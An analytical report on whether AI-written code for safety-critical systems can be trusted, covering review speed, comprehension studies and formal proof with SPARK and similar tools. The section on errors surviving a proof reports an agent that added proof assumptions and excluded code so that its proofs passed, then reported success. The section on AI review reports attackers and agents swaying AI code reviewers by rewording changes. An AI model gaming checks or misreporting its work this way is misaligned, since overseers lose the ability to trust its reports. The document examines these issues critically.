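The older scores are too dated to estimate what a company would get from a current tool. The tasks differ too much to show a precise trend, but models have clearly improved. In 2025, models struggled to write code that turned off a pair of wipers. A year later, one model could usually write a small controller that handled lost sensor data. Current models probably do better still.

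### What the studies leave out

The researchers mostly tested small programs against requirements that someone else had written, so better scores on the same measures would still leave large gaps in the evidence.

The tasks largely do not test whether a model notices missing requirements. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested only behaviour that the written task described, because failing a model for breaking a rule it had never seen would be unfair. In real projects, missing requirements are often the source of danger. An agent that passes all the hidden tests can follow a good description, but it may still fail to notice a bad one.

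Timing is also hard to judge in a simulation. An emulated microcontroller can show whether a pump switches off after a second without data, but not the longest time the code could take on the real chip, where it may share the processor with other programs. The cruise control and AUMOVIO studies didn't measure that maximum either.

The tests covered only some hardware faults. The simulated controllers had to handle missing and invalid messages, but they communicated with the equipment through lines of text instead of real electrical connections. The tests therefore did not cover faults such as a stuck relay that keeps a pump running after the controller correctly sends "pump off". They also did not include memory faults that change a stored value.

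The number of runs is also very small by safety standards. Even 15 successes out of 15 would provide almost no evidence about whether a controller fails once in 10,000 hours.

Coding rules can't fill these gaps, because they govern how code is written, not whether it specifies the right behaviour. The thrust reverser line with the extra condition `sensor_invalid` can comply with every MISRA rule and still let the reverser deploy in flight. A cruise control function that keeps an unsafe 10-metre gap at 100 km/h could also comply fully.

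Banks stresses that a project should apply the MISRA C rules within a complete development process, and calls it a myth that "MISRA C is all that is needed". Banks also advises adopting the rules from the start, because changing finished code to comply can introduce new defects. This is a reason to give an AI tool the rules before it writes the code, and to repeat the tests if the tool changes the code to satisfy a checker.

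### Which engineering tasks suit language models

In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examined how language models could be used throughout the development of safety-critical systems, not only for writing code. They found that the models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They warned against both rejecting the models without good reason and relying on them too much.

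Thomas and Wagner classify each use of a model by its potential impact, how autonomously the model works, and how well people can observe what it produces. A model is best suited to a task where a mistake would do little harm, a person decides what happens next, and the output is easy to check. Searching for comments that contradict the code fits, because an engineer can compare each comment with the code and reject false alarms. An agent that changes railway interlocking software and releases the new version by itself would be at the other extreme.

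By the same criteria, drafting a small C function from a reviewed requirement may suit a model better than drafting the hazard analysis. Mistakes in either can have serious consequences, but engineers can compile the function, check it against the coding rules and test it. They have no such checks for a hazard the model leaves out of the analysis, and a reviewer will find the omission only by thinking of the hazard independently.

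## Whether human reviewers can understand code as fast as AI writes it

A reviewer who checks AI-written code against its requirements has to understand it, and people read code far more slowly than AI tools write it. Whether this is a serious problem depends on how much the reviewer needs to understand and whether a company uses the tools to write the same amount of code sooner or much more code.

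### What it means to understand code

A person who understands a piece of code can predict what it will do, explain why it was written that way, and change it safely. Someone may have one of these abilities without the others. An engineer who reads the thrust reverser condition `deploy = on_ground AND (idle OR override)` can work out the result for all eight combinations of inputs in a minute. But the line doesn't show why the override exists. An engineer who doesn't know might think it's unnecessary and remove it, leaving mechanics unable to test the reverser.

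In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this kind of knowledge is the main product of programming. He called it a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is there, and can see where a new feature would fit. Naur thought that this knowledge exists in the programmers and that neither the program text nor the documentation can fully express it.

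His main example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, it several times proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

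Naur considered a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from the documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

On this view, code that an agent designed and wrote by itself is dead from the start, because no team has ever had its theory. The conclusion is weaker for a project that follows DO-178C, because its engineers have written the requirements and the architecture, so they already know what each function is for and how the parts fit together. They lack little of the theory if the AI tool only turns a detailed low-level requirement into a few lines of C, but much more if the tool also chose the design.

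Naur's evidence is also limited, since he describes only two cases, both involving large programs. His phrase "strictly impossible" is stronger than his next remarks, where he calls such a revival costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. A different theory may be good enough for a reviewer, who needs a correct account of why the code meets its requirements, even if it doesn't match what the author had in mind. The second group in Naur's example failed to change the compiler well, which is harder than working out what a given piece of code does.

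### How fast people can review code

Formal code review largely began with Fagan's 1976 IBM article, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. In a Fagan inspection, a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester study the code separately, then go through it together. One of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases it aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The team notes errors but doesn't stop to fix them. Because people find fewer errors after about two hours, Fagan allowed at most two two-hour sessions a day. If an AI tool wrote the code, nobody on the team can explain it from memory, so whoever prompted the tool has to study it first.

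One of Fagan's examples is a business program of about 4,400 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit tests found another eight per thousand, and acceptance tests and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, compared with an estimate of 62.

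That example is a single program described by the method's inventor, but later comparisons also found that reading code finds defects faster than testing. IfSQ's *Inspection is nearly twice as fast* summarises a 1987 paper on work at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, where inspectors found about 3.3 defects per hour of effort and testers 1.8. IfSQ's *Inspection is 80% faster than testing* cites two other papers for the claim that code reading found about 80% more faults per hour than testing. The two ratios are nearly the same, so they may partly rest on the same data.

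Reviewers who hurry tend to find fewer defects. For operating system code, Fagan planned on inspecting 150 lines an hour, after preparation at 125 lines an hour. The Aetna team inspected its simpler code at 539 statements an hour. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used several hundred inspections to relate effort per thousand lines to the effectiveness of the inspection, and its model was then used to set recommended speeds. According to an unsourced note on the snippet-sharing site Cacher, reviews work best below 300 lines an hour, and reviewers miss a significant percentage of defects above 500. These figures are only rough guides, partly because a quick review may find few defects when the code has few.

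Suppose two reviewers each read 10,000 lines of new code at Fagan's 150 lines an hour:

2 × 10,000 / 150 ≈ 133 person-hours

At four hours a day, the reviewers need almost 17 working days. With Fagan's preparation time, the total rises to about 293 person-hours. His full process, with four people and time for corrections, would take roughly 900 to 1,000 person-hours. These estimates don't depend on whether a programmer wrote the code in a year or an AI agent wrote it in an afternoon.

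Later changes add to the review time. Under Fagan's rules, if corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team must inspect all of it again. If an agent tidied up 600 of the 10,000 lines (6%), reinspection could take the reviewers another 133 hours.

Even with slow review, an AI tool can save time. If programmers wrote the 10,000 lines at ten lines an hour, writing and review would take 1,133 hours. A tool that cut the writing time to almost nothing would leave only the 133 hours of review, plus the testing the project needs either way. Review becomes a bottleneck when a company uses the time it saves to produce more code. In a DO-178C project, unlike at most software companies, the requirements limit how much code there is to write, because engineers must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

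### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells customer support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer merged. The company reached the goal in ten months, by which time about 90% of changes were labeled as written by AI. Other things also changed during that period, and the paper's main estimate is that AI use alone raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

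| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but it is more likely that many didn't have time to read it carefully.

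The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. He et al. warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and poor maintainability, and that a growing number of changes dilutes it. Bug fixes per developer increased by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for changes of all kinds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired new AI-written code or older faults.

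Reverts are an even weaker measure for safety-critical software. The thrust reverser's `sensor_invalid` condition does nothing until a sensor fails in flight, so developers could leave it in place for years, and the first sign of the fault might be a crash. A low revert rate mostly shows that the code had few faults that appear early and often, the kind tests are best at finding.

### How well people understand code that AI wrote for them

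In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks in Java. Each participant wrote a program for one task without AI and for another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a finished solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

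| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced by the participant with a chatbot | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

The difference in speed between self-written and chatbot code was only just statistically significant. Memory explained part of the difference, since participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the chatbot code. Using the chatbot saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. But they still missed more errors in the chatbot code, and the programs had passed all their tests.

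An independent reviewer, like a participant looking at unseen code, comes to the code for the first time, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that AI-written code is harder for the reviewer to understand. But programmers used to know their code better than anyone, and those who used the chatbot knew it less well. They didn't compensate by checking more, as screen recordings showed about as much testing of the chatbot code as of the self-written code. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

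The loss of understanding may be larger with agents, which edit the files themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own programs. Students who pasted the task description into the prompt and accepted edits automatically understood the least.

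The students had to answer mostly without looking at their code, which a reviewer never has to do. Those who had used the agent were worse than the others at recalling what the code contained and explaining what a given piece was for, but not at predicting how the program would behave after a particular change. The agent may therefore have harmed their knowledge of why the code was there more than their ability to work out what it did. When the students had to extend their programs without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from more complete programs.

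In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students did much better on the tasks with Copilot but understood the application no better. Those who understood it best looked back at what they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others. Because the study had only 15 participants, all of whom used Copilot second, it can't rule out a moderate effect on understanding in either direction.

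*Echoes of AI* (2025) was the first randomised trial to test whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next programmer to change. According to He and colleagues, it found no penalty when other developers later extended the code. That fits the Java experiment, because a newcomer starts without the author's knowledge whether or not the author used AI. The result is less relevant to a safety-critical product that the same team maintains for 30 years and whose engineers are supposed to pass on what they know.

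All the experiments used small programs, and the models they tested are now old. A better model needs fewer corrections, so the programmer may give its code even less attention, but the code may also be clearer. Oertel and colleagues mention both possibilities, and nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

### Over-trust and AI-assisted review

People who work with an automatic aid tend to rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: people follow wrong advice, and they miss problems that the aid didn't point out. A reviewer of AI-written code might accept a wrong comparison because the tool's explanation sounds convincing. If an AI review lists five other issues, the reviewer might never ask what happens when a sensor fails.

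According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanation can worsen over-reliance unless it makes checking the output easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. For code review, this suggests that engineers should read the code and write down their findings before opening the AI tool's review. That order gives up any time the tool might have saved, but it keeps the human review a separate check.

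An AI review may not save an expert much time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a language model's review. The model's review helped them find more minor problems, but it didn't help them find more of the serious ones or finish sooner. Its comments drew their attention to the parts of the code it mentioned.

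AI reviewers have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues collected real bugs that people had found in software projects and asked AI agents to review the changes that had introduced them. On the open-source projects, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, mentioned the known bug among its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases. A model released about five months earlier did so in 47.7%. The best agent also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, so an AI tool can catch bugs that human reviewers miss.

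The results were up to 25.5 percentage points worse on a large company's private code, partly because finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the program, and they sometimes relied on a misleading comment or description. None of the open-source projects was chosen for C or C++. The benchmark contains only bugs that someone eventually found, so it can't show how often an agent would notice a fault that stays hidden for ten years.

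AI reviewers' tendency to believe descriptions is a particular weakness when another AI tool wrote both the code and its description. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a security study in which the wording around a change systematically swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could practise on a copy of the review system got a bad change past it in every case tested. A coding agent that keeps rewording its change until the AI reviewer approves could also get a bad change through, even if nobody intended to deceive the reviewer. This is another reason, besides the errors that models share, not to count an AI review as the independent check a standard requires.

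### The case against reading the code

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin said he didn't read his agents' code because he couldn't otherwise benefit from their speed. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing the code to the output of a compiler, which he doesn't review either. That comparison has the weaknesses already described, but inspection rates support his point about speed, since someone who reads 150 lines an hour can't keep up with several agents.

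Other experienced programmers agreed with him. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a programmer who started in 1981, describes a dispute between "craftsmen", who insist on reading every line, and "shippers", who think reading code is a bad habit. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) takes a position between them. Its author still reads code, but chooses where to rely on automatic checks instead.

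Martin's practice soon changed. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a post from 19 August in which Martin wrote that he "barely" looked at the code, and that controlling the agents was hard work that needed all his engineering skill. He then described a cycle in which some agents diagnose and fix problems and others audit the fixes. By October, according to Seemann, Martin had "walked back on his harness use". The harness is the set of tests and other checks around the agents, so this doesn't mean that he had gone back to reading all the code.

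Seemann makes the more careful argument. He sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models. As people often say of self-driving cars, it would only have to be better than the human one. He doesn't claim that any process has reached that point. He also says that people and models are both prone to the most common mistake in writing tests first, which is failing to think of a test that is needed.

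Martin's checks would catch some dangerous errors. Mutation testing would probably expose the `sensor_invalid` condition, because a tool could delete it and no test would fail. But someone would then have to read the line to find out why. If the agent had left out a necessary response to a failed sensor, mutation testing would have no corresponding code to change, and every check could pass.

### Why safety engineers still read it

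Safety engineers use code reading as one of several checks, so it doesn't have to catch every error. At Aetna, the inspections left eight of the 46 known errors per thousand statements for the tests to find. If the tests caught 90% of the errors that reached them, about one error per thousand statements would get through. Without the inspections, between four and five would get through unless the company improved its tests enough to make up the difference.

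A company could try to show that replacing human review with an AI reviewer makes the process better, as Seemann proposes. For a web shop, it could count the faults that customers report under each process. For flight control software, the failures that matter are too rare to count, so the company would have to argue that the new process is better without measuring the result.

The criticality levels in DO-178C already determine how closely people must check the code. This approach is similar to the selective one in *Agentic Code Quality*, except that the project sets the level in advance through a hazard assessment, and a programmer who is short of time can't change it.

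Someone also has to answer for the result. Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the model wrote the bug, and the judge replying, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I can sentence you." He compares this to Denmark's approval of Tesla's driver assistance system in June 2026, which leaves the driver responsible for what the car does. Holding someone responsible can be unfair if they have no real chance to notice an error in time. A reviewer who has to approve twice as many changes as last year is in a similar position.

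In experiments from the 1990s, however, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). AI tools may weaken that feeling. In the student experiment *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who had used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those who had worked without AI.

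Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether the people responsible for code understand it, because a signature doesn't show that they do. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it. They would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. Together they would have to cover every important aspect, though no one person would need to know everything. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that part and hold back any release that depended on it until they could explain it.

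The proposal is meant for companies that develop advanced AI, but it would suit a maker of braking or flight control software at least as well. An auditor could ask the engineer who approved an AI-written function what it does when a sensor fails, which requirement specifies that behavior, and what else would have to change if the sensor were replaced. Because the auditor would check only a sample, this would take far less time than a second full review. The answers would also show whether the 133 hours of reading had taken place.

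## Whether mathematical proof can replace reading the code

Tests cover only a sample of inputs, and reviewers can't read as fast as AI tools write. Formal verification is another way to check code. Engineers state exactly what the code must do, and a proof shows that the code does this for every input the statement covers.

The statement to be proved is the specification, written in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. The proof is a series of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification. A program called a checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Finding a proof can be very hard, but Brown, Delseny and colleagues note in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that checking a finished proof automatically is usually trivial.

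This difference suits AI output. A model may fail many times before it finds a proof, but a sound checker, meaning one that never reports a property as true when it might be false, rejects the failed attempts. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. People then don't have to trust the model, but they do have to trust the checker and the specification.

Much of the recent work uses SPARK, Dafny, Verus or Lean. SPARK is a restricted form of the Ada programming language, with a proof tool called GNATprove. Dafny is a language from Microsoft Research, Verus is for programs written in Rust, and Lean is both a programming language and a system for writing mathematical proofs. The tools for SPARK, Dafny and Verus break the task into many small statements, called proof obligations, and pass them to automatic solvers. In Lean, a person or an AI model writes more of the proof, and a small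 core program checks it. The solvers are large programs, so anyone relying on SPARK, Dafny or Verus usually has to trust more than a small checker.

### The thrust reverser with a contract

The specification of a single function often takes the form of a contract. The precondition states what must be true before the function runs, and the postcondition states what must be true afterwards. For the thrust reverser, an engineer could write this contract in SPARK:

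```
procedure Set_Deploy
  (On_Ground, Idle, Override, Sensor_Invalid : in Boolean;
   Deploy : out Boolean)
with
  Pre  => True,
  Post => Deploy = (On_Ground and (Idle or Override));
```

The precondition is `True`, so GNATprove has to show that the code gives `Deploy` the value in the postcondition for every combination of inputs. The original line passes easily because it contains the same expression as the postcondition.

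The line with the added sensor condition would meet the contract only if this equation held for all 16 combinations of the four inputs:

`((on_ground AND (idle OR override)) OR sensor_invalid) = (on_ground AND (idle OR override))`

It fails for the five of them in which `sensor_invalid` is true and the reverser should stay closed. In one of these, only `sensor_invalid` is true, so the aircraft is in the air with a failed sensor. GNATprove would report that the postcondition might fail, and could give these values as an example. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) show such a message for another program, ending "(e.g. when N = 10)". The engineers would learn that the code is wrong without anyone reading it.

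A tester could also run all 16 combinations, but not every possible altitude, speed and temperature. A solver can treat the altitude as an unknown number and check all its values at once. If a programmer typed 5,000 feet instead of 2,500, the proof would fail, and the solver might return 3,000 feet as a counterexample.

Whether the proof catches the sensor condition depends on the specification:

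| Specification | Faulty line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The code has no run-time errors, such as overflow | Passes | The line does no arithmetic that could overflow |
| `Deploy` depends only on `On_Ground`, `Idle` and `Override` | Fails | The line also uses `Sensor_Invalid` |
| The contract above | Fails | Five combinations give the wrong result |
| The contract above, with the precondition that the sensor is valid | Passes | The added condition is always false when the sensor is valid |

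SPARK has a notation for the dependency rule in the second row, according to *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. In the last row, GNATprove would also require proof that the sensor is valid wherever the program calls the function. The error would get through if someone recorded the sensor's validity as an assumption instead of proving it.

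### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows applicants to replace some reviews and tests with proof. EASA accepts the supplement but not as a stand-alone document, so an applicant must plan how to meet the objectives of both DO-333 and DO-178C. The table combines Brown and colleagues' 2010 description of the draft rules with the account of the final version in *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013).

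| Task | What proof changes |
|---|---|
| Checking source code against low-level requirements | Proof can replace the review if the requirements are in a formal notation |
| Checking derived requirements | People must still judge whether each one is right and has a reason to exist |
| Checking that a formal requirement matches the original | A new task, done by review or analysis |
| Testing the program against low-level requirements | Proof can replace some of these tests |
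| Testing the program on the target computer | Still mandatory |
| Measuring structural coverage | Four other checks can take its place where proof has replaced tests |

An applicant that proves properties of the source code must also show that the compiler preserved them in the object code. If the applicant proves properties of the object code directly, the usual objectives for the executable program still apply. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that DO-333 then adds an objective for checking the verification results.

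Structural coverage provides no information about a proof, so engineers must instead justify every assumption behind the proof and show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. They must also show that each output depends only on the intended inputs, and look for extraneous code.

Moy and Ledinot report that DO-333 requires the search for extraneous code to use "review or analysis (other than formal)", because no practical proof tool can find all of it. At Airbus, someone reads the source code to look for parts that can never run. People therefore still review even fully proved code, though much more narrowly than usual.

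Proof has replaced some unit tests of critical software on the Airbus A380, A400M and A350. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as contracts, another step produces the C code, and a proof tool checks the code against the contracts. Airbus still tests how the parts work together, including timing and hardware. When Airbus began this work, the standard in force, DO-178B, didn't fully recognise proof as a substitute for tests, so the company had to persuade the authorities to accept it as an alternative method. A company with a new way to check AI-written code could also try to persuade them, but Airbus had engineers who could explain both the code and the method.

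The proof tool needs qualification if its results replace a required check. AdaCore assumes TQL-5, the least demanding level, for GNATprove, but Level A or B software might require TQL-4 if the applicant also dropped other checks. The language model that wrote the code and helped with the proof wouldn't need qualification for the properties that GNATprove verifies, so the applicant would avoid the main obstacles to qualifying one.

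Proof tools can be hard to qualify too. In a 2017 report for NASA, Wagner and Cofer investigated having the tool write out its proof as a certificate that a separate program can check. The applicant would then qualify only the checking program.

### FORGE

Wei and colleagues built a system called FORGE to supply some of the evidence that vibe coding lacks. FORGE takes a set of written requirements and works in a loop:

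1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a controller in a restricted form of Java, starting with the overall structure and ending with the details.
2. FORGE compiles the code and checks that every requirement has some corresponding code.
3. It converts the Java into formal models for three proof tools.
4. If a proof fails, FORGE turns the failure into an instruction, and the language model corrects the Java.

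Dafny checks that each mode change in the controller meets its contract. The tool FDR4 checks that the controller can't reach a state where it accepts no more events, or get stuck in an endless series of internal steps. The proof system Isabelle checks that every mode has an operation available and that certain conditions always hold.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three published designs. They ran it on each design ten times without feedback from the proof tools and five times with it.

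| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Passed without feedback | Passed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a small ground robot | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Last Response Engine, which keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that looks for the source of a gas | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

The successful runs took two or three rounds and about one to 15 minutes each, excluding the time the model spent writing. In 15 further runs, the model received compiler and conversion errors but not reports of failed proofs. All 15 final versions failed at least one proof, which is good evidence that feedback from the proof tools accounted for the successes.

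An early version of FORGE generated some proof obligations that amounted to proving that "true" is true. The proof tools accepted them, so FORGE would have reported success too easily. The researchers wrote stronger obligations and added a check for trivial ones. Anyone who sees only a list of passed proofs could miss that some of them are trivial.

A more basic limit on what the 15 successes show is that FORGE generates the Dafny contracts from the Java, not separately from the requirements. If the robot was required to turn five metres from an obstacle and the model wrote three metres in the Java, the contract would probably also use three, and the proof would succeed. The researchers acknowledge that their requirements check finds missing code but not incorrect code.

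The researchers list other limits. They used one language model and three small, similar controllers, and FORGE handles only Java. Nobody has qualified the programs that convert the Java or proved that the formal models mean the same as the code. The researchers describe the result as evidence for an assurance case, "not a certification". FORGE spares developers from reading the formal models, but in normal use they are still supposed to review the Java at each stage of writing.

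### What AI models can now prove

AI models now do far better at proving software correct, and on much larger programs, than they did on two older benchmarks that Wei and colleagues cite. In CLEVER, models solved about one of 161 problems that required verified programs in Lean. In DafnyComp, the success rate fell by 92% when a proof had to cover several functions that depended on each other.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to write security software in SPARK, including encryption and a messaging program. The agents wrote nearly all of the collection's 77,700 lines, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. The human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs in the agents' part of the collection. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while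 a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand, but calls this single comparison illustrative.

The total of 49,280 overstates the guarantee. GNATprove showed that some basic functions, such as the AES cipher, compute the right result. For the communication protocols and the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, it showed only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflow. A proof of that kind would not catch the thrust reverser's added condition.

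AI models have also proved properties of software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). In November, AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had taken four weeks to prove key security properties of compiled code from the messaging app Signal.

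These results show that the work of writing proofs no longer rules out formal verification for large programs. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. But a program can have the proved security properties and still do the wrong thing. For example, a flight control program that never reads outside its memory could still deploy a thrust reverser in the air.

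Toolmakers are bringing the method to safety-critical work. In November 2026, *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026) reported plans to use Verus for high-integrity systems. The same month, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* promoted GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proof. AdaCore's slogan is that it "proves every line".

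This is a vendor's claim, and no independent evaluation is known. "Proves" could mean anything from the absence of overflow to full compliance with the requirements, so a buyer would need to know which properties the product proves and who wrote the contracts. In a separate trial, an engineer at AdaCore used an AI agent to translate part of an unmanned-vehicle program from C++ into SPARK. The translation worked, but the engineer said the automatic proof got "not very far". Philipp's agents got much further, though mostly on new code that they could write in an easily proved form.

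### Errors that survive a proof

Philipp's project contains two examples of faulty code that passed every proof. In one encryption scheme, a function always packed two bits into each number, which was right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove found nothing because the code had no run-time errors. The fault showed up only in tests with the official values for the larger versions.

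The other fault was in the implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. The agent put two values in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. The proofs succeeded, and a connection to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. No contract specified the order of the values, so no proof obligation covered it.

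These faults are typical of what remains after a proof. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in aircraft software already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code. Proof is best at catching coding errors, so it may help least with the errors that now cause the most trouble in such software.

Errors are harder to find if the same model writes the specification and the code. A model that misreads the end points of AUMOVIO's engine-speed range could write that error into the contract and then prove that its code satisfies the contract. Philipp proposes that independent agents write separate versions and tests from the same standard. This might expose some misreadings, but different models often make the same mistakes.

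Agents may also weaken the proof to make it pass. When an agent in Philipp's project couldn't prove some obligations, it added statements that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned such statements. The agent then excluded parts of the code from proof. A simple search can find both the assumptions and the exclusions, but some exclusions are legitimate, such as code that communicates with the operating system, so a person has to judge each one. Proof therefore removes the need to trust the agent only if the agent can't change what the proof assumes or which code it covers.

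A proof about source code also leaves the compiler unchecked. Philipp used an ordinary compiler, which could have introduced errors after the proof. A company could use a formally verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, or check the object code directly, as the recent Anthropic and DeepMind work did for security properties. *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) described an earlier proof of concept for checking object code under aviation rules.

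Timing needs separate evidence because a contract like the thrust reverser's doesn't include a time limit for the code. Airbus uses formal tools to calculate the longest running time and the greatest memory use from the executable program. The calculations rely on a description of the processor, and engineers still have to test the real computer for hardware faults.

Finally, a proof depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. The thrust reverser's contract assumes that `on_ground` is accurate, but in an aircraft its value comes from sensors. If the engine is at idle and a faulty sensor indicates that the aircraft has landed, the line will permit the reverser to deploy in flight, even though it has been proved correct. Preventing this requires a better requirement or another sensor, and the hazard assessment should identify the need for either.

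### Reading only the specification

Supporters of AI-written proofs suggest that people could read the specification and leave the code to the checker. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026) describes one example, PDD Kit, from GitHub's research group. The tool turns a developer's stated intention into a Verus specification and proves that an agent's code meets it, using tests where a proof isn't feasible. On a demonstration online shop, the developer reread only the intention, not the generated code line by line. The tool also found existing bugs.

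For safety-critical software, a company would have to show that the formal specification matches what the developer meant. If an AI tool translates the developer's intention into that specification, the translation is another place where an error could go undetected. DO-333 requires a review or analysis of this step.

How much reading the approach saves depends on the software. The thrust reverser's postcondition is as long as its code and contains the same expression, so an engineer who reads the contract has practically read the code. The approach saves more reading when a complicated calculation has a simple result. A function that sorts a list may use an intricate method, but its specification only needs to state that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original list.

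The Signal project gives an idea of the size of a large specification. AI Founders contrasts the agents' 6.5 million lines of proof with 26,000 lines that people wrote, and argues that the scarce human work is now in the specification. The reading saved depends on how those 26,000 lines compare with the length of the code, since nobody would have read the proof anyway. At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, one person would need about 173 hours to inspect 26,000 lines, or 43 days at four hours a day.

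A short specification can also be hard to judge. AdaCore's guide includes a procedure that replaces every X in a list with Y. Its postcondition requires every position that held X to hold Y afterwards, but it doesn't restrict the other positions. A procedure that overwrote the whole list with Y would also meet it. Anyone who read that code would quickly see the mistake, but someone who read only the postcondition would have to notice that a requirement was missing.

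The example comes from teaching material, and AdaCore's procedure does change only the right positions. Still, the example shows how easily even specialists can leave part of the behaviour out of a contract. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions, because proofs have become easier to produce. They welcome AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs, but warn that a checked proof applies only to the model and specification it uses.

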